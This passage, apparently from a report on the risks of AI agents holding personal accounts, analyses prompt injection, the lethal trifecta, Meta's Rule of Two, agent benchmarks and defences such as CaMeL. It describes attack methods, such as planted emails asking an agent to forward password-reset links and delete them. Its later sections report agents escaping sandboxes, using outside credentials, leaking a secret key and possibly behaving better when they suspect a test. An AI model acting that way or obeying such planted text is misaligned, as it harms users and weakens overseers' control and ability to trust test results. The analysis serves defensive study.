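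Hardy's remedy doesn't carry over neatly either. Tymshare's programmers could write into the compiler which authority went with which file, but an agent's model chooses the authority at each step, after reading the stranger's text. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had just opened a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. This would protect it from the attack, but it could not log in to the airline afterwards.

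The confused-deputy argument shows that an agent can be hijacked, but not how easily. In August 2026, Willison discussed a test commissioned by Anthropic in which all 720 injection attempts against its newest models failed. He wanted more independent confirmation.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent puts private data at risk when it can access that data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send information out. His premise is that models sometimes obey text they read, so an attacker can use the untrusted content to tell the agent what to collect and where to send it.

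Two tools that are fairly safe separately can complete the trifecta together. Suppose one agent can read the passenger's mail, including messages from strangers, but can't send anything, while another can browse the web but has no access to her logins or private data. If she gives both tools to one agent, a stranger can email an instruction to open a web page with her booking reference added to the end of its address. If the agent follows it, the page's owner will find the reference in the site's records. This is the clearest reason to expect an agent with two kinds of access to be riskier than two agents with one each.

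Simon Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He advises removing one of the three, usually the last, though that can be difficult. In July 2026 he described how a researcher got Claude to reveal a user's name, city and employer by having it follow links that spelled them out one letter at a time. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

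Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule based partly on the trifecta. It also draws on a rule for the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs* and which tells programmers not to combine untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's version, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
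- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant receives a spam message containing instructions to collect and forward the inbox's contents. The developer could let the assistant read only email from trusted senders (removing A), deny it access to real data (removing B), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after approval (restricting C).

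The trifecta covers only stolen information, so it would miss the fake shoe review, whereas Meta's rule also covers changes such as purchases. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed this but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to anything private. A Meta researcher replied that property B includes any system that matters, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". This answers the objection, but developers must then decide which systems matter, which may be the hardest part of applying the rule.

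The refund errand needs all three properties because the agent reads a private inbox containing other people's messages and then submits a claim, so the rule just requires the agent to ask for approval. The rule also applies only to the properties an agent has within one session, so it could fail to stop an injection that the agent copied into its notes and acted on in a later session. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

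### Counting the routes between accounts

The number of routes between accounts grows faster than the number of accounts. A *route* is a pair of accounts where something an agent reads in the first can lead it to change something in the second. An agent with read and write access to five accounts has 5 × 4 = 20 routes, since each account can affect the other four. Five agents that each hold one account and can't communicate have none. More generally, if an agent can read r accounts and write to w, and b accounts are in both groups, it has rw − b routes.

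| Arrangement | Calculation | Routes between accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reads and writes in ten accounts | 10 × 10 − 10 | 90 |
| One agent reads and writes in five accounts | 5 × 5 − 5 | 20 |
| One agent reads five accounts and writes in one of them | 5 × 1 − 1 | 4 |
| Five separate agents, one account each | 5 × (1 × 1 − 1) | 0 |

Going from five accounts to ten increases the routes between them from 20 to 90. With five accounts, making four read-only removes 16 of the 20 routes.

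The number of routes between accounts is only a rough guide to risk, because a route from the calendar to a music playlist counts as much as one from the mailbox to the bank. It also leaves out harm within a single account. An agent that can access only the mailbox can still forward its contents to a stranger.

Keeping agents from communicating is also difficult, because they can do so through the accounts they use. For example, the mail agent might send an invitation that the calendar agent reads. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes how a compromised agent with few privileges could forge a message that a more privileged agent accepts as genuine.

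Adding agents may not divide the access at all. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined three coding agents in 13 configurations. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, and worked out who could cause each one. In OpenAI Codex's approval modes, the main agent could cause 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with a reviewer's consent. In "Full Access" mode, it could cause all 599 alone.

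Chen and colleagues give an agent 1 point for each outcome it can achieve alone and half a point for each that needs one other participant. In the approval modes, the main agent scores (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764. Each helper agent that Codex starts gets the same score because it receives the same powers. Chen and colleagues call this replication, as opposed to separation, where two participants have to cooperate. Similarly, if the passenger gives five agents all five of her passwords, each agent has 20 routes. The study covers what the rules of programmers' tools permit, so it doesn't estimate how often anything goes wrong. Nobody has shown that household agents follow the same pattern.

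### Why the mailbox is worth more than its scope

The mailbox matters more than the other four accounts because websites send password-reset links there. Anyone who can read the passenger's mail can use those links, so a credential that only allows reading mail may open many other accounts.

An attacker would only need to enter the passenger's email address on a shop's "forgot password" page, which makes the shop email her a link, and then send a message asking her agent to pass the link on. In an example Willison invented, a cheerful email asks the assistant to forward any password-reset messages and delete them from the inbox, so the owner would probably notice nothing. An agent with read-only access could not forward or delete the message, but if it could also browse the web, it could leak the link in a web address or open the link itself.

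To work out which accounts the agent can reach through the mailbox, we can list the accounts it holds, add every account that those can reset, and repeat until the list stops growing. Suppose the passenger's mailbox can reset 12 accounts, including the one with her phone company. If the phone account lets its holder redirect text messages, we also add every account that can be reset with a code sent to her by text.

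The argument fails for any service that requires something the agent can't reach, such as a bank that also asks for confirmation in its own phone app. Narrow tokens help less than one might expect, because a token limited to the airline's messages still gives access to its password-reset links. The passenger would be safer using a separate email address for account recovery and never connecting it to the agent, or choosing an agent whose software hides reset messages, as Meta says Muse's does. This argument depends less on claims about AI than the others do, because anyone can check how a website resets passwords, and the only other premise is that someone can mislead the agent.

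### The largest possible loss

David C suggests judging a system by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. For money, this is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose the passenger has $4,000 in her current account and $15,000 in savings. The figures below are illustrative, and a bank's daily transfer limits would reduce the last one.

| Arrangement | Largest loss | What has to happen first | Chance of getting the money back |
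|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends the wrong $289 flight | $289 | She buys the ticket herself | Depends on the fare conditions |
| An agent has a card capped at $120 | $120 | The agent pays for the wrong thing or pays a dishonest shop | The card issuer may reverse the payment |
| An agent has her full bank login | $19,000, plus anything it can borrow in her name | The agent sends transfers | Poor once the recipient has moved the money |

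The most an agent can lose with the bank login is about 158 times the most it can lose with the capped card. If every failure cost the maximum, the agent with the login would have to fail about 158 times less often to have the same average loss. If the bank could recover 80% of the money, the agent would still have to fail about 32 times less often.

The $289 in the chatbot's row is the cost of one bad recommendation, but people can lose their savings by following a series of them. Losses from a chatbot's advice therefore have no fixed maximum, unlike losses on the capped card. The passenger has some protection because she makes each payment herself and may reconsider.

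*AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Faulkner, 2026) describes an attacker who hijacks an agent to make a large transfer, which the bank approves because the login looks legitimate. Faulkner compares this with Zelle, a U.S. payment service whose fast, irreversible payments attracted fraudsters. He runs a fraud-prevention company, so he has a reason to emphasise the danger. But his scenario requires only that a bank can't tell an agent from its customer, and the Truist executive who built his own agents also suspected this.

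A spending cap does nothing for the passenger's personal information, and a leak of that is harder to reverse than a payment.

### Many copies of one model

A human assistant's mistake usually affects one employer. Millions of people may use agents built on the same model, so one flaw can affect them all on the same day. If a million agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake on a given day, and the mistakes are independent, there will be about 100 a day, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. If the mistakes all have a common trigger, such as a faulty update, there may be none on 9,999 days out of 10,000 and a million on the remaining day. The average is the same, but a bank's complaints department could cope with 100 mistakes a day and not with a million at once.

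Real agents would fall somewhere in between. They have different accounts, instructions and harnesses, and a provider that sees the same failure thousands of times can fix it for everyone.

Agents might also cause trouble by all doing their job well. Hedges, in *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, argues that they threaten the cheap deposits on which banks depend. Hedges, a former chief data officer of Visa, borrows an example from the banking analyst Tom Brown. A customer tells an agent to get the best interest on any cash above $10,000, keep it insured and avoid fees. The agent then moves the money whenever another bank pays five to ten *basis points* more (0.05 to 0.10 percentage points). The argument has four premises:

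1. Many customers leave money in accounts that pay little interest because moving it is a nuisance.
2. Agents remove the nuisance.
3. Many customers will let agents move their money.
4. Agents with similar instructions will tend to move it in the same direction at about the same time.

It follows that banks paying low rates will have to raise them or lose deposits quickly. Hedges estimates that about $23 trillion in deposits and investments could move. He also cites an analysis in which banks could lose 20% or more of their *net interest income*, roughly what they earn on loans minus what they pay savers, within three to five years. These are forecasts about customers who mostly don't yet have such agents.

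An agent would not remove all the nuisance of switching banks. On $20,000, an extra five basis points of interest is worth $10 a year. If the money normally earns 4% but earns nothing during a two-day transfer, the move costs about $4.40 in lost interest. The customer would need to stay at the new bank for about 160 days to break even. If rates changed every month, an agent that followed Brown's rule literally would cost her money. Instant transfers would remove this problem. The agent would also need permission to move money, and Hedges acknowledges that the industry still has to settle how agents prove their authority.

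The history Hedges recounts is somewhat reassuring for banks. An account from the brokerage Merrill Lynch drew more than $200 billion out of banks within five years, when regulation capped the interest banks could pay. After a 1982 law let banks offer market rates, they kept their customers. The episode supports the claim that people will move money for a better return, though probably for much more than ten basis points. It also suggests that banks would respond to agents by paying savers more, which would reduce their profits but benefit savers.

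Hedges advises banks to assume that the change takes two or three years, which gives them time to adjust. A bank run happens within days, so his argument would extend to one only if many agents reacted to the same news at once. Copies of one model with similar instructions could plausibly do this, but the argument that they would depends almost entirely on the fourth premise.

### Instructions that leave things out

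Agents can also exceed their principals' intentions without being attacked. The passenger asks her agent to get her refund. She doesn't say whether it may dispute the charge with her card company, complain to a regulator in her name or cancel her brother's seat to claim for both. She can't list every condition in advance, so the agent has to guess, and her credentials let it act on many wrong guesses. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies about the same gap between what an agent can access and what it is authorized to do.

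Each additional account gives the agent more ways to guess wrong. If it can use only the mailbox, the worst it can do when seeking the refund is probably send a foolish email. If it can also use her card account, it might dispute a charge that the airline was about to repay.

Human assistants also manage with incomplete instructions, but they usually know their employer's habits, ask when unsure and have something to lose. Willison made a similar point when OpenAI said it wanted people to trust its agent as they would a competent colleague. He wrote that he would lend a trusted friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it.

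Better models could weaken this argument more than the others. A model that understands people well should make fewer bad guesses and be better at noticing when it needs to ask. Narrower credentials help only if the unwanted action is outside their scope. If the passenger wanted white shoes and forgot to mention it, a spending limit won't stop the agent from buying her a black pair.

### The dispute over full autonomy

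Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face conclude in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They oppose agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people have set. They see benefits in less autonomous agents, so they could accept a shopping agent that has a card with a spending limit and asks before each purchase.

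The claim that risk rises with autonomy holds only if access stays the same. An agent that checks a bank balance every night, for example, is highly autonomous but can't move money. Human oversight, the proposed remedy, also depends on people paying attention. In one test Anthropic published, most participants approved a plainly dangerous command.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, and argue that people can limit its power without limiting its capability. They point out that people can oversee a system without approving its every action, for example through audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the security principle of *least privilege*, which gives each program only the access it needs. On this view, ordinary controls can contain much of the risk even if models remain easy to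 mislead.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such controls can work, but only if they block every way to reach an outcome. The coding agent OpenCode has a planning mode that keeps the main agent from using the usual file editor. The agent can still edit files from the command line, so all 537 outcomes available in the normal mode remain possible. The planning mode of Google's Gemini CLI removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

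Controls on combinations of actions are less mature than controls on single actions. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named "aggregation bounds", roughly limits on what individually permitted steps can add up to, as one of the main unresolved gaps. An agent with five accounts would need such limits. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore stronger for a company whose security staff can restrict each agent to a few systems than for someone at home who gets tired of permission screens and hands over her mailbox password.

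Part of this disagreement is about how often things go wrong, which none of these arguments can settle. The expected loss from a group of agents is N × p × L, where N is the number of tasks, p is the chance that a task goes badly wrong and L is the average loss when it does. We can estimate how large L might be from an agent's credentials, and we can tell from how prompt injection works that p is above zero. But p could be one in a hundred or one in ten million. For a million purchases with $120 at stake in each, the expected loss would be $1.2 million in the first case and $12 in the second.

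In September 2025, three years after he helped to coin the term "prompt injection", Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way, though he thought it was only a matter of time. The lack of such a theft might mean that p was low, or only that few agents yet had access to that much money.

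## Controlled tests of what agents can finish and how often they are misled

Controlled tests can provide part of an estimate of p, the chance that a delegated task goes badly wrong. They measure how often an agent fails when nobody interferes, and how often it follows a planted instruction once it has read one. They can't measure how often an ordinary user's agent will come across such an instruction.

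### How a computer-use test works

In a computer-use test, an agent works on a desktop in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that testers can reset to the same state before every run. The agent receives an instruction and a limited number of steps. When it stops, a script checks the machine to see whether the agent succeeded.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 such tasks for ordinary programs, including a browser, an email program and a spreadsheet. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's cookie data and checks that they are gone. An agent passes whether it deletes them through the menus or by typing a command. People completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model 12.24%. On tasks that needed several programs, no model completed more than 6.57%. Models often clicked in the wrong place or kept repeating an action. Claude scored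 14.9% on this test in October 2024.

By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a corrected version of OSWorld. But a typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes, so Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab built a harder test. *OSWorld 2.0*, published in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours.

One of them resembles the refund errand. The agent has to claim travel expenses through an old company portal. It reads the rules in a PDF, finds the receipts in a mailbox and the matching charges at a bank, and looks up the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent also needs to ask the user, who is played by a second language model. The lab runs its own copies of the mailbox, bank and portal, and no real money moves.

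When the agent finishes, the scoring software compares the result with a list of checkpoints, 27.25 per task on average. Most check simple facts about files and records. Language models judge the rest, such as whether an email suits its purpose, and these judgments make up 11.53% of the total score.

### Full and partial scores on OSWorld 2.0

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark's full score as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and its partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints that pass. An expense claim that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets 96% in the partial score and zero in the full score. A zero may seem harsh if the only mistake is a file name, but not if the claim gives the wrong bank account for the payment.

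In the June paper, the best agent completed 20.6% of tasks in full, and newer models have since done better. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 44.33% on *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's partners. The table also includes results collected by Steel.dev, which tracks published scores and notes how each run differed.

| System | Tasks completed in full | Partial score | Source of the run |
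|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's developers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5, best entry | 44.33% | 77.67% | Listed by Snorkel AI without details |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, on a subset that runs offline |

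The two Opus 5 entries differ by almost 13 points despite using the same effort setting, and the leaderboard doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the developers changed some tasks and grading between the June and August versions. The best full score has risen from about a fifth to between a third and just under a half, but it would be unwise to rank the models from this table.

The two scores together also show how far agents get on tasks they don't complete. A completed task gets 100% partial credit, so Opus 4.8 must have averaged (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6), or 43%, on the tasks it didn't complete. The best Opus 5 entry averaged 60%. When an agent is working in someone's accounts, a partly finished task can be worse than one it never started. For example, the agent may cancel a passenger's old flight and then fail to book the new one.

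GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. Agents also had trouble with some tasks that people find trivial. On one booking page, a pop-up moved around the screen. The agent saw the close button in a screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked a few seconds later.

In its best setting, Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computing per attempt. At a completion rate of 20.6%, each finished task cost roughly $350, including the cost of failed attempts.

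### Mistakes by the scoring software

Scoring scripts sometimes mark a completed task as a failure. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five older benchmarks, including the original OSWorld, had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people checked 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The review found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the script had not recognised it. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken. For example, one task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

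If a benchmark reports a success rate of 40%, but 10.7% of the recorded failures were really successes, the true rate would be about 46%. However, Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, and grading scripts can also mark failed attempts as successes. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a script that checks only the places along a walking route, so an agent could submit a driving route through the same places and still get credit. Its developers searched for such loopholes before release, partly by letting strong agents attempt the tasks.

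### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, sums up what a model can do in a single length of time. It collects tasks, mostly in software development, and finds out how long each takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The length refers to the person's working time, and the model may finish much sooner. METR estimates the horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours can be written as

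p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon to find the point where a model fails half the time, but only five of its 228 tasks took a person at least 16 hours. One extra success on those five could shift the estimate by many hours, so METR calls estimates in this range unstable and doesn't give precise values above 16 hours. The uncertainty was already large for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour estimate had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*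 (Lee, 2026).

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that METR added much longer tasks and found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week. It also says that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, and the human times for the longest tasks are apparently estimates, so they deserve less confidence than METR's earlier numbers.

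In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. With h = 16 hours and b = 1, a value chosen only to simplify the arithmetic, the formula gives a success rate of 80% on 4-hour tasks, 95% on 50-minute tasks and 99% on tasks of about 10 minutes. Few people would let an agent move their savings if it had a 50% chance of failing, so the 10-minute figure would be more useful to them than the 16-hour one.

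The tasks are also unlike most household errands. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that they must all be scorable by computer, that none involve other agents, and that mistakes carry a penalty in very few. With an airline claim, by contrast, another party decides whether it was done properly, and a wrong click can forfeit the refund. The OSWorld 2.0 results support part of this criticism. Only 11.1% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were also easy for agents. How long a task takes a person is therefore a weaker guide to its difficulty for agents on a desktop than in programming.

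Models may also look better on work with a checkable answer than on work that needs judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes two assessments of Claude Mythos 5.2 that fit this pattern. METR found the model substantially better than its predecessor on verifiable tasks, while a biology exercise revealed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

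### Succeeding every time

Someone who hands an agent an expense claim every month needs it done right every month, and an average success rate doesn't show whether it will be. *τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests for this consistency by running each task several times. The tasks are customer service requests to a shop or an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The agent has a rulebook and tools for changing orders or bookings, and a script compares the final database with the correct one.

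Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate tries at the same task. If it succeeded in c of n recorded tries, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. The benchmark then averages this over all tasks. For example, if an agent succeeds in six tries out of eight, its average is 75%, but its estimated chance of four successes in a row is 15/70, or 21%.

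Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different chances of succeeding at a task on all eight tries. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 60% chance of success on every try at every task. The first agent's eight-try score is still 60%, but the second's is 0.6^8, or 1.7%. The first is much easier to use because its user soon learns which tasks not to give it. GPT-4o, among the best models at the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its eight-try score on the shop tasks was below 25%. Those results are old, but the measure is still used.

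Small errors also add up within a single run, as they did for AutoGPT. On the same assumptions as before (independent errors, any of which ruins the task), an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of finishing a 50-step task. Claude Opus 4.7, making one tool call at a time, averaged 318 steps on OSWorld 2.0. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would have a 4% chance of finishing a task that long.

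It actually completed 13.9% of the tasks, and the calculation could have missed by more, because real errors cluster in particular tasks instead of occurring independently. If an agent misunderstands the company's expense rules, it will get many checkpoints wrong in that task and perhaps none in the next. Opus 4.8 completed one task in five, but it would have completed only about one in 11 million if it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a chance of 54.8%. Errors can also cause further errors, as when an agent misreads a date and carries it through ten later steps. Other errors, such as clicking twice on the same tab, do no harm.

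Error recovery changes the result most. If this agent repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its chance of finishing rises to 95% over 50 steps and 73% over 318. The agents in the OSWorld 2.0 study were poor at recovering from errors. They devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovery and repair, and sometimes submitted work without fixing problems they had noticed. They also rarely asked the simulated user for help. In one visa application, weaker agents submitted the form without the financial evidence instead of asking for it.

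### Tests with planted attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could finish ordinary tasks and whether they would follow hostile instructions planted in the material they read. The tests used a simulated office mailbox and calendar, chat service, travel agency and bank, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases that each paired a task with an attack. The attacks worked on the best-performing agents less than 25% of the time, and a separate program that screened for attacks reduced the figure to 8%. Even without an attack, the models of the time solved fewer than 66% of the tasks, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent was unable to carry them out.

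*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 public competition with much more determined attackers. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 succeeded, which is only about one in 30, but a real attacker can keep trying. When the researchers reused the strongest attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models weren't consistently safer.

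Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, criticise AgentDojo for placing hostile text at the end of fixed tool results, because real attackers would hide it better. Their platform, released in May 2026, imitates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack, PayPal and the trading app Robinhood. It has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 contain attacks. The attacker is either an outsider trying to mislead an innocent user's agent or the user. An automated attacker rewrites each attack until it works on a stand-in agent, and people then review it. Software decides whether the attack succeeded against the agent under test by inspecting the simulated account, for instance to see whether PayPal sent the money.

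Agents built with Google's development kit did worst against outsiders, whose attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time. When the user was the attacker, OpenClaw running a DeepSeek model did worst, at 59.6%. Attacks on Claude Code, the most resistant agent, still succeeded about a quarter of the time. The most successful attacks often split a request across several messages or apps so that each part looked harmless. In one case, separate notes in different apps led an agent to change a contact's details and later send that contact a payment.

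Agents resisted more attacks in PayPal and travel booking, where money was at stake, than in Gmail, WhatsApp or a calendar. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent with access to a user's mailbox can reach many of the user's other accounts through it. Some agents also requested several actions at once, carried out the harmful one, and only then said they couldn't help with it.

Rates like these are weak evidence of how hard real criminals will try. Chen and colleagues used more than 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 of computing. A thief might do that to rob a corporate treasury, but would hardly do it to steal what one person planned to spend on shoes. But they tuned their attacks on a stand-in, while a thief could tune them on the product the victim uses. The simulated PayPal also has no fraud department and no way to request a refund, so a successful attack proves that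 the agent sent the payment, but not that anyone would have lost the money.

### Attack rates in system cards

Anthropic publishes attack success rates in its *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and The Decoder reported those for Opus 5, released in July. One of the tests comes from Gray Swan, a security company.

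| Model and setting | Attempts by the attacker | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no added safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, with safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's test | Up to 15 | 5.5% |
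| Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, in a browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Opus 4.6 appears at both ends of the table. No attacks succeeded on the restricted coding task, but attackers who kept trying succeeded most of the time when the model controlled a screen. A model's attack success rate therefore means little without the setting and the number of attempts.

The newer models are clearly better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test, with 2.6%, and Opus 5 beat it a month later. A model that scores zero on the 129 browser scenarios could still be vulnerable. Even if the scenarios were independent random samples of the attacks an agent will meet, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would pass them all about one time in 20. And they aren't random, because testers can include only attacks they have thought of. The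 DTap results look much worse partly because that study tested older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and partly because its attackers used different methods.

Even a low rate can matter to an agent that reads a lot. If it opens 200 hostile pages, each with an independent 1% chance of misleading it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. This figure is probably too high because it assumes independence. If each attempt on Opus 4.6's screen control had an independent 17.8% chance of success, practically every attacker would have succeeded within 200 attempts, but more than a fifth did not. Some attacks work on a given model almost every time, and others never work however often the attacker repeats them.

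The result also depends on how many hostile pages an agent meets, which these tests don't measure. If the passenger's agent opens 100 pages a day and one page in 10,000 is hostile, it will meet an average of about 3.65 hostile pages a year. If each has a 1% chance of misleading it, the chance that it is misled at least once during the year is about 3.6%. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and testing a model in a laboratory can't provide a better one. An agent that reads every message in a public mailbox might meet hostile text daily, while one that visits only two airlines' websites might never see any.

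### Separating the plan from what the agent reads

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a defence that assumes the model will sometimes fail to recognise an attack. Most other defences try to make the model better at recognising attacks. CaMeL uses two language models and an ordinary program that runs the steps. One model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan before the system opens any email or web page. The other reads untrusted content but can't call any tools.

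Suppose the passenger asks her agent to send her brother the number of the cancelled flight. The planning model might write:

```
notice = search_mail("cancellation", sender: airline)
number = extract(notice, "flight number")
send_mail(to: brother, text: number)
```

The reading model handles the second line by taking the email and returning a flight number. If the email also contains an instruction to forward her booking details to a stranger, the reading model may well be fooled, but it cannot send anything, and the planning model never receives the email's text. The program that runs the plan also records where each value came from, and before it sends the message, it checks a rule about who may receive information from her mailbox. This record serves much the same purpose as Hardy's capabilities, because it keeps authority attached to the data.

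CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without its protection. It has the most trouble when the right plan depends on what the agent reads. If the passenger says "do whatever the airline's email asks", the planning model can't write the steps in advance. Somebody also has to write the rules about who may receive what, and if the rules are too strict, the user has to keep approving exceptions.

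CaMeL also can't guarantee that the information the agent reads is true. A false email could still make the agent send the brother the wrong flight number. The fake shoe review in the earlier example would still work if the plan was to buy whichever pair had the best reviews.

Later work has strengthened the case for this kind of design. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates close to zero. Chen and colleagues also conclude from DTap that warnings in an agent's instructions are not enough and that the software around the model has to enforce limits.

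Agents lose much of their performance when CaMeL is extended to screen control, because they normally decide where to click by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write out all the possible branches of a task beforehand. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve on OSWorld without this restriction. An attacker could no longer add steps, but could still alter a page so that the agent took the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. The loss is about seven percentage points for tools with a few well-defined functions, but it may be close to half of an agent's performance if the agent has to work in any website.

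### Overreach without an attacker

Agents sometimes overstep their limits even when nobody misleads them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an external tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its *sandbox*, an enclosure meant to isolate an agent from everything else, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

Agents behaved similarly on ordinary office tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* reports on 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about a third of the tasks, an agent bypassed the visible interface, and in about 14% it extracted data that the application keeps hidden. One agent repeatedly shut down a word processor and ignored the warnings about recovering documents. Another published a project that still contained a secret access key. Some of these shortcuts would be acceptable to the user, so the percentages are not rates of harm. But an agent that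 works around obstacles may also try to bypass a bank's confirmation screen.

Anthropic's newer models break out of test sandboxes less often than its older ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out, so the honest response to those was to give up. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

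Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was in a test more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The drop from 39% to 3.1% may be real progress, but some of it could come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test, and it would have less reason to suspect one in the passenger's mailbox.

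## Trials with live accounts and real money

In a live trial, people give an agent working accounts, goods to sell or money to spend, and other people write to it for their own purposes. If the agent sends a payment to a thief, the loss is real, unlike in a simulated test.

### Agents of Chaos

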